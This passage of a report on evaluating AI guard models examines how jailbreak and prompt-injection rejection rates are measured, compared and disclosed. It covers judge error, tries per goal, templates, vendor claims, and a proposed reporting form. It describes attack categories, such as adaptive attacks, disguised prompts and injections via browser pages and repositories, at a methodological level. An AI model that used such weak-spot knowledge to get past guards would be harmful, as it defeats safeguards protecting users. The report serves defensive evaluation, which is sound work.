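Errors by the automated judge can also hide successful attacks. In a sample of 600 responses, it missed 23.6% of those that people had labelled as successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the others. If it made errors at those rates on every attack, an attack would have to succeed about 98% of the time to reach the 75% threshold. The true number of universal jailbreaks may therefore be higher than reported. The sample included responses from earlier Claude and GPT models, but none was a successful jailbreak in the final human labels, so the judge's miss rate on those models is unknown.

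### What the leaderboard leaves out

FAR.AI's attacks are not adaptive. Some include a second message, but it is fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out methods that revise an attack in response to the target, because each one requires a new, resource-intensive search. They acknowledge that such methods can be especially effective against the most robust systems, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for the two models with no universal jailbreaks.

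The leaderboard also tests whole systems through their developers' public interfaces, so the results don't give a rejection rate for any guard.

FAR.AI presents the test as part of its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which asks developers to protect their models against known, readily available jailbreaks. A system that fails the standard lacks protections that other companies already use, but one that passes isn't necessarily secure.

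Claude Fable 5 shows how quickly such results can change. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted access to the model in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. The government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, after Anthropic dealt with the problem. FAR.AI tested the model two weeks later and found no universal jailbreaks.

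## When figures for two guard models can be compared

Published rejection rates of, say, 99% and 95% can be used to rank two guards only if both figures estimate the same kind of quantity and each is a valid measurement of it. Chouldechova and colleagues set these conditions for comparing attack success rates, and they apply to rejection rates too.

They illustrate the first condition with a medical example. If researchers compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, they could not tell which drug was better, however many patients they enrolled.

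### What each figure estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues define what an attack success rate estimates by writing a threat model with three parts. Each part has a counterpart in a guard test:

| Part | In an attack study | In a guard test |
|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | which answers count as harmful | the policy that decides which prompts are harmful |
| Distribution of goals | which harmful requests attackers make, and how often | which harmful prompts the guard will face, and how often |
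| Conditions | the attacker's access, knowledge and budget | the same, plus the guard's version, threshold, position and instructions |

Evaluators also have to choose how to combine several tries at the same goal. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for a rival method. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, for the 89%, Huang and colleagues had collected 392 answers to each request and judged the one that an automated scorer ranked highest, while for the 31% they had judged a single answer. If each answer had only a 1% chance of being harmful, a set of 392 would include at least one harmful answer about 98% of the time. The first method may still be better, but readers can't tell from this comparison.

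The number of tries can affect the success rate of an attack more than the jailbreak method does. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 undisguised requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with highly random sampling, and 83% succeeded at least once. Chu and colleagues had earlier reported a success rate of 31% for the same requests with one try each, and 88% for their best jailbreak with about 50 tries. The two teams used different judges, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable. Still, much of the gap between 31% and 88% could come from the extra tries.

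Miss rates for two guard models aren't directly comparable if one is calculated per request and the other per prompt. In Bassani and Sanchez's template test, a request counted as missed if any of its five variants got past the guard. A guard with a 10% chance of missing each variant, independently of the others, would have a miss rate of 41% under that rule and 10% if every variant counted separately.

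### Errors by the judge

A test of a whole system needs a judge to decide which attacks succeeded, and judges make mistakes. Let α be the true attack success rate, TPR the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. (These are the judge's error rates, not the guard's.) Then

expected observed rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

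Suppose 1% of 10,000 attacks succeed, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%. It recognises 90 of the 100 successes and wrongly adds 198 of the 9,900 failures. The observed rate is 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of the recorded successes are errors. The lower the true rate, the larger this share becomes:

| True attack success rate | Observed rate | Share of recorded successes that are errors |
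|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.4% | 30% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 69% |
| 0.5% | 2.4% | 82% |
| 0% | 2.0% | 100% |

A guard that halved the true rate from 1% to 0.5% would seem to reduce it by only about 15%.

Judge error can also make a useless guard look effective. Suppose a guard blocks 9,000 of the 10,000 attacks, and those 9,000 would all have failed anyway. The true rate stays at 1%. But in those cases the judge is now given a stock refusal, which it is unlikely to misclassify as a harmful answer. If it misclassifies none of them, it wrongly counts only 18 of the other 900 failures as successes, and the observed rate falls from 2.9% to 1.1%.

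Evaluators who know the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

At low rates, the result is very sensitive to the FPR. An observed rate of 2.9% implies a true rate of about 1% if the FPR is 2%, but about 2.1% if the FPR is 1%. Measuring an FPR of 2% to within half a percentage point would take about 3,000 human-labelled failed attacks. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) used 596 human-labelled responses of all kinds. A dedicated classifier recognised 97.4% of the harmful ones, while three general chat models used as judges recognised between 6% and 65%. The same attacks could therefore produce very different success rates under different judges.

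That paper recommends correcting the attack success rate for the judge's precision, the share of its recorded successes that are real. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) multiplied observed rates by precision, and in one case the attack method that had looked strongest became the weakest. But precision depends on how often attacks succeed. The judge in the example above has a precision of 98% when half the attacks succeed and 31% when 1% succeed. Using the 98% figure to correct the results in the second case would leave the observed rate almost unchanged. Even the right precision would give 0.9% instead of 1%, because multiplying by precision doesn't add back the successes that the judge missed.

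The problem gets worse when a goal counts as achieved if the judge flags any one of many answers. A judge with a false positive rate of 2% and independent errors would wrongly flag at least one of 100 harmless answers 87% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

Using the same judge for two systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against both systems and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. They also cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order.

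The judges may also define success differently. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counted answers that people had labelled "partially successful" as successes. An evaluator who required complete instructions would record a lower success rate for the same answers.

A rejection rate on labelled prompts avoids these problems because the evaluator only has to compare the guard's verdict with an existing label. The same is true for an output guard if the test uses a fixed set of labelled responses. If the main model generates new responses during the test, someone has to label them before the guard's verdicts can be scored.

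The existing labels can still be wrong. Two guards tested on the same items are scored against the same label errors, but those errors can favour a guard trained on labels with the same mistakes.

### Policies and positions

Two guards can score differently on the same prompts because their developers disagree about what is harmful. The Qwen team compared several guards on two public datasets. On Aegis, WildGuard had an F1 of 89.4 and ShieldGemma-9B had 70.3. On OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma-9B led by 82.1 to 72.1. The team attributes such differences to policy and suggests that some dataset creators label borderline prompts safe because they expect the main model to answer them responsibly, while others want to stop risky prompts at the start.

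Supplying the same written policy to every guard removes some of this disagreement, but not every guard can use one. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested five guards that accept custom policies. Only the two gpt-oss-safeguard models could read a whole policy and list every rule that an item broke, so the other three took only a version of the test that checks one rule at a time. A score on one version of the test is weak evidence of performance on the other.

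The comparison also depends on which text the guards check. On Qwen's English tests, PolyGuard had a higher average F1 than WildGuard on prompts (87.0 compared with 85.8) but a lower one on responses (74.0 compared with 79.9). *TRACE* scores 18 guards separately on prompts, final responses and the reasoning that a model writes before its response. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses.

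### Instructions and unclear verdicts

Many guards are language models that receive each item inside a template, which tells them what to do and how to answer. Young ran five guards on all 1,445 test prompts with seven templates: five based on the guards' own formats, one based on another guard's format and one generic. These are accuracies in percent:

| Guard | Lowest | Own template | Highest |
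|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.8 | 85.8 | 86.8 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.1 | 81.1 | 82.3 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 59.1 | 60.2 | 62.4 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 54.3 | 60.4 | 61.1 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 48.6 | 63.2 | 69.3 |

ShieldGemma-2B can rank third or last among these five guards, depending on its template. None of the five did best with its developer's template, so requiring those templates would be fair but would not show any guard at its best. About 35% of the prompts are harmless, so these figures are not rejection rates, and a template that raised accuracy might have done so by making the guard flag fewer prompts.

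Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied least between templates but fell most on Young's new prompts. This is a counterexample to Young's suggestion that guards whose accuracy varies little between templates may also generalise better.

Some of the variation between templates may be random. *DynaGuard* (2025) ran each guard several times with different random seeds. On six public tests, ShieldGemma's F1 had a standard deviation of 5 to 11 points, while GuardReasoner's was always below 1. *DynaGuard* also failed to reproduce the published F1 of 77.5 for NVIDIA's NemoGuard on the WildGuard test, measuring 64.5 instead. The standard deviation over three runs was 7.7 points, so chance could explain part of that gap.

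Another source of disagreement is output that contains no readable verdict. In Young's template test, 13–21% of Nemotron-Safety-8B's outputs were unreadable. Suppose a guard flags 800 of 1,000 harmful prompts, passes 50 and gives unreadable output on 150. Its rejection rate could be any of these:

| Treatment of unreadable outputs | Rejection rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as misses | 80.0% |
| Leave them out | 94.1% |
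| Count them as rejections | 95.0% |

How to count an unreadable output depends on what the product does when it can't read a verdict. If the product blocks the prompt, the evaluator can accurately count the output as a rejection, but must then also count unreadable outputs on harmless prompts as false positives. In the guard test in *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), an unreadable output blocks the action and counts as "unavailable", an explicit "unknown" counts as an abstention, and every case stays in the denominator.

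*HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, which compares 35 guards, excludes unreadable outputs from its published scores. In the worst case, this removed 421 of 1,709 items (24.6%). According to the paper, excluding these outputs can raise a guard's score but never lower it, compared with counting them as errors.

If a guard model has a middle label, such as Qwen3Guard's "controversial", testers can count it as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), and choosing the better mode for each test can raise the average score. Qwen reports an average F1 of 90.0 for its largest guard on seven English prompt tests, compared with 87.0 for PolyGuard. Qwen states below the table that its average uses the higher-scoring mode for each test. With the same mode on every test, the average is 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), both below PolyGuard's.

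Switching modes is defensible because an operator who knows its policy can choose the mode that fits. But an operator would have to choose before seeing the test results, and developers of other guards could also improve their results by choosing a threshold for each test.

### Language, length and version

A high score in English may not carry over to other languages. On a multilingual test of toxic prompts, Qwen measured these F1 scores:

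| Guard | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| NemoGuard-8B | 95.4 | 21.1 |
| WildGuard-7B | 93.9 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict mode | 92.1 | 88.4 |

The guard that came first in English would be a poor choice for a service with many Arabic-speaking users.

How evaluators shorten long prompts to fit a length limit can also affect results. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's template puts the policy at the beginning and the text to classify at the end, so cutting off the end removes text that the guard should check, and cutting off the beginning removes the policy. Two evaluators could get very different results from the same long prompts without noticing why. *Same Operation, Different Permission* gives all its guards the same limit of about 32,000 tokens, but this does not ensure that they handle long text equally well.

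A new version of a guard can differ from the old one in both ability and policy. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested several versions of Llama Guard on items based on the EU AI Act. Average F1 was 0.130 for the first version and 0.478 for the second. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that Meta first trained Llama Guard on six categories of harm and later adopted a list of 13. A score from a new version may therefore reflect a different definition of harm as well as a better classifier.

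### What shared benchmarks settle

In February 2025, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* that they had found no benchmark suite built specifically for guards. They ran 15 defences on a common collection of harmful and harmless prompts. Developers now often test on the same few public datasets, so the prompts, labels and mix of attacks within each dataset are the same for every guard. The guards can still differ in their false positive rates and their exposure to the test data.

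Developers also choose which datasets to average, and that choice can change which model scores higher. *GLiGuard* (2026) averages five datasets for prompts, all among the seven that Qwen averages. Over Qwen's seven, NemoGuard leads Llama Guard 3 by 82.9 to 79.4. Over only GLiGuard's five, Qwen's figures put Llama Guard 3 ahead by 86.2 to 84.6.

"F1" can also mean two things. Some papers calculate it for harmful items only, while others, including *GLiGuard*, average that score with the F1 for harmless items and call the result macro-F1. In one test of 945 responses, the same verdicts gave HiveTraceGuard-Pro a macro-F1 of 0.821 and an F1 of 0.671 on harmful items. Neither figure is a rejection rate. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0 had a higher rejection rate on one of Zizzo and colleagues' test sets than on another (94.4% against 91.6%) but a much lower F1 (0.560 against 0.911). The set with the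 lower F1 had about 27 harmless prompts for each harmful one, compared with about five in the other, and the guard also flagged a larger share of its harmless prompts.

Two teams can get different results for the same guard on a dataset with the same name. Llama Guard 3 8B had similar F1 scores on OpenAI Moderation in Qwen's test (79.5) and in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (79.0), but on ToxicChat it scored 53.8 in Qwen's test and 29.9 in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*. WildGuard's ToxicChat score was also much lower in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, at 43.5 compared with 70.8, so a mistake in running Llama Guard probably does not fully explain the gap. The teams may have used different parts of the dataset or different labels.

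Running every guard in one setup avoids many of these differences, but combining several measures into one ranking requires weighting them. Wang and colleagues averaged five normalised measures: attack success, the share of attacks passed, false positives, delay and memory use. They ranked Meta's Prompt Guard first but noted possible gaps in its detection. A small, fast guard can rank first in this way because it uses little computing power, which matters less to an operator worried about dangerous requests.

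*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* instead combines 19 groups of tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the 19th root, so one score near zero pulls the whole result towards zero. Protect AI's injection detector received 0.0003 out of 1, but many of the groups test for harmful content, which it was never meant to detect. The developers' own guard came third of the 35, or fifth without the three groups built from their internal data.

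They ran each guard with its published template and settings, but warn that an unexpectedly low score for a competing guard may be due to the code they used to run it. To judge the effect of size, they therefore rely mainly on comparisons between different sizes of the same guard.

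## What a report of a rejection rate should contain

Many comparisons between guards fail because developers left out a detail such as the threshold, the number of tries or the treatment of unreadable outputs. Developers know most of these details by the end of a test and could publish them in a page or two.

The form below has a minimum set of fields for anyone who publishes a rejection rate. It has a fuller set for guards whose failure could cause serious harm, such as guards that block help with biological weapons and guards for agents that can spend money or read private files.

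### The minimum set

| Field | What to report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | name, exact version, test date, and whether it checked prompts, responses or both | a new version or position can change the rate |
| Settings | threshold or decision rule, template, length limit, treatment of unreadable outputs | each of these can change a verdict |
| Policy | the written rules that decide what is harmful | two guards can disagree because their policies do |
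| Test set | sources, collection dates, number of prompts, and the mix of harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections | a different mix can reverse a ranking |
| Results by category | rejections and totals for each kind of attack and each language | an average can hide a weak category |
| False positives | flags and totals on each named harmless set, at the same threshold | a guard that blocks everything rejects 100% |
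| Uncertainty | 95% interval, number of templates, and whether the interval allows for them | similar prompts carry less information than their number suggests |
| Overlap | any use of the test set or its sources in training or in choosing the threshold | familiar attacks are easier to catch |
| Tries | attempts per prompt or goal, and how the tester combined them | more tries give an attacker more chances |
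| Judge | error rates against human labels, if a judge decided the results | a judge's errors can outnumber the real successes |
| Tester | who ran the test, who paid, and any stake in the result | a developer can choose tests that suit its own guard |

Counts are more useful than percentages, because readers can use them to calculate intervals or to reweight the categories to match their own traffic. A developer can also publish a file with one line per prompt that gives a code number, the category, a code for the template and the guard's verdict. If two developers do this for the same test, anyone can run a paired comparison or resample by template without seeing the prompts.

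*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, also recommends an error analysis. For a guard, that means reading the misses and describing what they have in common. Ten misses from one template probably need a different fix from ten unrelated ones.

A published policy can be precise and still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a rule, unrelated to safety, that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as undesirable.

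A developer who builds a guard on another company's language model usually can't list everything that model was trained on. The developer should write "unknown" rather than leave the answer blank, since readers may take a blank to mean there was no overlap.

### The fuller set for high-stakes guards

| Field | What to report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks | results on attacks new to the guard, and how the tester knows they are new | this helps separate ability from familiarity |
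| Overlap audit | search methods, cutoffs and matches found | a word search can miss paraphrases and shared templates |
| Adaptive tests | the attackers' access, knowledge, budget and stopping rule | the result depends on how hard the attackers tried |
| Best attack found | how many goals it achieved and how much effort it took to find | attackers reuse whatever works |
| Outside check | who reviewed the evidence and what they could see | a developer may overlook or play down its own guard's weaknesses |
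| Retesting | the date of the next test and any events that would bring it forward | new jailbreaks appear after release |

The stopping rule determines when the attackers give up or move on, for instance after the first success, after 100 tries at a goal or on a fixed date. The tester should set it in advance. Otherwise a developer could end the test while no attack has succeeded, or repair the guard after each success and report only the hours since the last repair, which never include a successful attack. Repairing a guard during a test is sensible, but the report should then give the results for each version.

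### Rewriting "rejects 99% of adversarial prompts"

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim. "The guard flagged 990 of these 1,000 prompts" is descriptive. "The guard rejects 99% of adversarial prompts" is inferential, because it extends the result to prompts outside the test. "The guard is better than its rivals" is evaluative, and also depends on whether the rejection rate is the right measure of quality. Advertisements often make inferential or evaluative claims with evidence only for a descriptive one.

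Here is a fuller statement for the guard that rejected 990 of 1,000 prompts. All other details are invented.

> Guard X 2.1 checks prompts only. In June 2026 its developer ran it once on each of 1,000 adversarial prompts, at a threshold of 0.80, with the guard's standard template and published policy. It gave a readable verdict on all 1,000 and flagged 990. It flagged 499 of 500 jailbreaks that people had shared online in 2023 and 2024, 298 of 300 jailbreaks that a language model wrote in 2025, and 193 of 200 prompt injections from 2025. The prompts came from 100 templates, ten from each, and three of the templates also appear in the guard's training data. Allowing for the shared templates, the 95% interval for the overall rate is 96.9% to 99.7%. At the same threshold, the guard wrongly flagged 60 of 4,000 ordinary customer chats (1.5%) and 80 of 1,000 harmless questions about computer security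 (8%). An outside firm wrote 200 new attacks after the guard's training ended, and the guard flagged 164 of them (82%, with a 95% interval of 76% to 87% if the attacks are independent). Five of the firm's testers then attacked the guard for 40 hours each. They knew its policy but saw only whether it flagged each prompt. They had up to 100 tries at each of 50 goals and moved on after the first prompt that got past the guard. They got past it for 21 goals, and for 12 of those the main model gave an answer that two human reviewers judged harmful. The reviewers agreed on 20 of the 21 cases. The developer paid for all the tests.

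The first interval assumes a correlation of 0.3 between verdicts on prompts from the same template, which gives an effective sample size of about 270.

An advertisement is too short for all this, but it could summarize the results in two sentences and link to the full statement: "Guard X 2.1 flagged 990 of 1,000 known adversarial prompts and 1.5% of harmless customer chats. It flagged 82% of newly written attacks, and testers who could adapt their attacks got past it for 21 of 50 goals."

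### How four published reports compare with the form

The reports on these four guards, all from 2025 or 2026, have different strengths:

| Guard | What its developer discloses | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | policy, meaning of each label, results in strict and loose mode, results by language | comparison scores are F1, which combines misses and false positives; one headline average uses the better mode for each test |
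| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | overlap with a public test set, number of unreadable outputs, settings used for rival guards | published scores exclude unreadable outputs |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | attackers' queries, most serious attacks found, share of real traffic refused | main models, rewards and some questions changed between tests, so the counts don't isolate differences between designs |
| NeuralTrust's guards | thresholds, prompt counts, false positives, results by attack, language and industry | no confidence intervals, overlap audit or adaptive attacks |

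Readers can't recover a rejection rate from an F1 score alone. On a test with 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, all three of these guards would have an F1 of 0.90:

| Rejection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| 82% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 100% | 22% |

Qwen could solve this by publishing the two rates next to each F1 score.

NeuralTrust, which sells guard models, gives enough detail about its July 2026 tests for readers to check its main claims. At a threshold of 0.85, its jailbreak detector caught 92.0% of 10,800 jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of 10,800 harmless prompts. The company also tested Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, which caught 74.1%, and Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shields, which caught 33.0%. It claims its detector leads them by 18 and 59 percentage points "at matched false-positive rates".

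The detectors' false positive rates don't match. NeuralTrust's detector flagged about 248 harmless prompts, while each rival flagged at most five, for a rate that rounds to 0.0%. Even at the strictest threshold NeuralTrust published, its detector's false positive rate was 2.1%. A matched comparison would require a threshold high enough to bring that rate close to zero, and NeuralTrust doesn't report its detector's rejection rate at such a threshold. Its detector may still be the best of the three, but these figures aren't enough to establish that.

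The results for toxic text show why a report should give the false positive rate at the same setting as the rejection rate. At its strictest setting, NeuralTrust's toxicity detector caught 88.6% of toxic texts with a false positive rate of 1.5%. Bedrock caught 88.1% with a false positive rate that rounds to zero. NeuralTrust's detector therefore caught about 54 more toxic texts than Bedrock but wrongly flagged about 160 more harmless ones. NeuralTrust's claimed lead of four to six points comes from looser settings, where its false positive rate was 2.4% or 3.4%.

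NeuralTrust acknowledges that building the test around its own categories and industry scenarios gave it another advantage. It calls the comparison indicative rather than a definitive ranking.

The company's most impressive figure is for its detector of indirect prompt injections, which caught 99.8% of 11,149 injections. NeuralTrust states that these came from the same collections as the training data. It also breaks the result down by source. The number of misses in this table follows from its rounded rates:

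| Source of the injections | Number | Misses | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, emails, code and tables | 7,487 | 0–3 | 100.0% |
| Mixed material written by a language model | 3,047 | 0–1 | 100.0% |
| Two smaller collections | 144 | 0 | 100.0% |
| Outputs of an agent's tools | 127 | 1 | 99.2% |
| Files in code repositories | 291 | 14 | 95.2% |
| Web pages read by a browser agent | 53 | 10 | 81.1% |

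The first two sources supply 94% of the injections and almost none of the misses. For a company that wants to protect a browser agent, the relevant figure is 81.1%, with a wide 95% interval of about 69% to 89% because the sample is so small. NeuralTrust calls this the detector's weakest result, but a buyer who saw only the headline figure would expect one miss in 500 instead of about one in five.

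False positives also vary between customers. The jailbreak detector flagged 0.6% of harmless prompts in the airline scenarios and 5.7% in the energy scenarios.

NeuralTrust also altered its test prompts in ten ways, for example by adding typos or replacing letters with similar-looking ones. Most of these changes raised the share of attacks that the jailbreak detector caught, by as much as 7.8 percentage points. The company explains that the disguise itself is a sign of an attack, but a detector that had learned to flag any unusual text would show the same improvement. To rule this out, NeuralTrust would have to report false positives on harmless prompts altered in the same ways. It seems to have left the harmless prompts unaltered, since its total of about 129,600 test inputs equals the 21,600 original prompts plus ten altered copies of each of the 10,800 attacks.

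Readers can find these problems only because NeuralTrust published its thresholds, false positives and results by source. A vendor that advertised only the 99.8% would have given critics much less to check, so buyers shouldn't treat a report with visible weaknesses as worse than one with no details.

### What existing norms ask for

No official or industry document covers every field in the form. These three come closest:

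| Document | Version | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | initial public draft, January 2026 | automated benchmark tests of language models and agents | voluntary |
| UK AI Security Institute's principles | first edition, with a template for developers | safeguards against misuse of advanced AI systems | recommended practice |
| MLCommons jailbreak benchmark | v1.0, 2026 | how well language models resist jailbreaks | voluntary industry test |

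None of them is binding. A buyer could still make any of them a condition of a contract.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced its draft in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and took comments until 31 March 2026. The draft groups its practices into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, it asks evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to qualify their claims. (The centre that wrote the draft was then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from October, it has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

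A companion document from NIST, AI 800-3, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions outside the set. A count of 990 out of 1,000 directly gives only the accuracy on the fixed set. To estimate accuracy on similar questions, NIST uses a statistical model that allows for differences in question difficulty, and demonstrates it on results from 22 language models.

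The closest international equivalent, the first best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, does not cover adversarial tests. The network has ten members, including the US, the UK, the EU and Japan (UK AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). Its document, completed in July 2026, excludes safeguard testing and red-teaming, even when evaluators can automate them (AAIMES Network, 2026). A developer could therefore follow this guidance in full and still have no instructions for the test behind a "99% of adversarial prompts" claim.

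The UK institute deals with that kind of test directly. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from before the institute changed its name in February 2025, sets out five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and any assumptions.
2. Describe the safeguards planned for the finished system.
3. Gather evidence that they work, from red-teaming, fixed datasets or automated attacks, and have third parties produce or assess some of it.
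4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and write down why.

Most guard reports omit the first step, which is to state which attackers the guard must stop. A fixed test set can support the claim that a guard stops amateurs who copy jailbreaks from the internet, but a claim that it stops skilled attackers needs adaptive tests. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* also gives an example of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) based on the estimated effort needed to evade the safeguards.

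MLCommons measures whole language models, but developers could adapt two of its ideas for guards. One is the resilience gap, which MLCommons defines as the drop in a system's safety score when it comes under attack. None of the 39 models it tested scored as well under attack as without one. For a guard, the equivalent would be

resilience gap = rejection rate on plain requests − rejection rate on the same requests in disguise.

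On Bassani and Sanchez's veiled requests, for example, Llama Guard 3 8B has a gap of 31 percentage points.

A report can also sort attacks by how they work. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) describe a classification that puts every prompt in exactly one category, so that different organisations can report results for the same categories. They argue that well-known styles of jailbreak otherwise crowd out less visible ones. In its announcement of this work, MLCommons (2026) also recommends measuring a judge's accuracy separately for each family of attacks, because an overall figure can hide families on which the judge is less accurate.

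MLCommons removed the names of the systems from the results of its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, an earlier draft release. Readers could learn how the field as a whole was doing, but they could not compare products.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation and industry department (ISED), is the closest match to the minimum set. It recommends that evaluators state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact system and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. It covers AI evaluations in general, so it doesn't mention a guard model's false positive rate. ISED also warns that rigid reporting rules could encourage developers to game them.

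### Does disclosure help attackers?

Most items on the form, such as the prompt count, the confidence interval and the name of the company that paid for the test, don't show an attacker how to get past a guard.

Results by category are more sensitive. An attacker who reads that a detector catches 99% of one kind of attack and 75% of another knows to try the second kind first. Withholding the breakdown gives some protection if the guard runs only on its developer's servers, but if attackers can download the guard, they can easily measure the rates themselves, and withholding mainly keeps buyers uninformed.

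Staged disclosure deals with this by giving different readers different amounts of detail. ISED distinguishes three audiences:

| Audience | What it could receive for a guard test |
|---|---|
| The public | all minimum fields, with sensitive categories described in general terms |
| Trusted bodies, such as government institutes | results for every category, descriptions of successful attacks and, after vetting, the prompts |
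| The guard's developer | everything needed to repair the weaknesses |

The right-hand column applies ISED's general advice to guards. Timm and colleagues similarly published shortened transcripts of successful jailbreaks and sent the unredacted versions privately to the companies concerned. UK AISI also suggests that developers share their full justification with third parties and publish a version without sensitive details.

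Developers can abuse staged disclosure by withholding embarrassing results on the pretext that they are dangerous. The public version should therefore always include the number of successful attacks and the lowest rejection rate in any category, even if it doesn't name the category. An outside reviewer can confirm that the withheld details are sensitive.

### Does it cost too much?

Reporting the minimum set adds little work to a test. The developer already has the version, threshold, template and prompt counts, and can compute intervals with a few lines of code. The main extra work is running the guard on harmless prompts, which takes little compute for a small classifier, and having people check the labels.

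Adaptive testing can be expensive. Attackers spent 1,736 hours on Constitutional Classifiers++, and a small company with a filter for rude language can't afford to pay for that much testing and doesn't need it. ISED says disclosure should be proportionate to a system's potential impact and risk, which is why the form has two sets.

A developer that can't afford to collect the data for one of these fields can make a narrower claim. For example, "Flagged 990 of 1,000 published jailbreaks; we have not tested adaptive attacks" is an honest advertisement and costs nothing extra. Developers can also share the expense of testing by having one organisation collect and label the prompts for many guards.

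### Can evaluators report on a private test without exposing it?

ISED proposes releasing only part of a test, so that developers can't train on all of it, and using the withheld part as a control. Evaluators can do this with AILuminate's practice and official sets. ISED warns that developers can generate new training data from any released prompts, so the withheld part may have to be large. Evaluators still disagree about how large it should be.

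Some evaluators add canary strings, which are unusual sequences of characters, to published test data to help developers find and remove the data before training. This works only if developers search for the strings and nobody copies the prompts without them.

Third-party testing lets an organisation without a stake in the result keep the test prompts. NIST is building a similar programme for other AI systems, the voluntary AI Technology Evaluation, which tests models on data they have not seen before and scores them with common metrics (Defense One, 2026). It starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it doesn't yet offer a test for guard models.

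Outsiders still have to trust that the organisation used the test set it describes. A cryptographic hash can provide part of that assurance. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single character of the file gives a completely different code. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before testing any guard, the organiser puts the prompts and labels in a file with a long random number and calculates the hash.
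2. It publishes the hash, the date and the number of prompts.
3. After the test, it gives the file to an auditor, or to everyone once it retires the prompts.
4. The auditor recalculates the hash. If it matches, the organiser has not changed any prompt or label since publishing it.

An organiser that wants to reveal only some prompts can hash each one separately, but must add a different secret random number to each prompt before hashing it. Without these numbers, a developer could hash thousands of known jailbreaks and look for matches.

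The hash doesn't show that the labels are right or that the prompts resemble real attacks. An organiser could also register ten test sets and later mention only the one with the most flattering results, unless it has to report on every set it registers. So an auditor who can read the prompts is still needed, and the report should name the auditor and say who paid for the audit.
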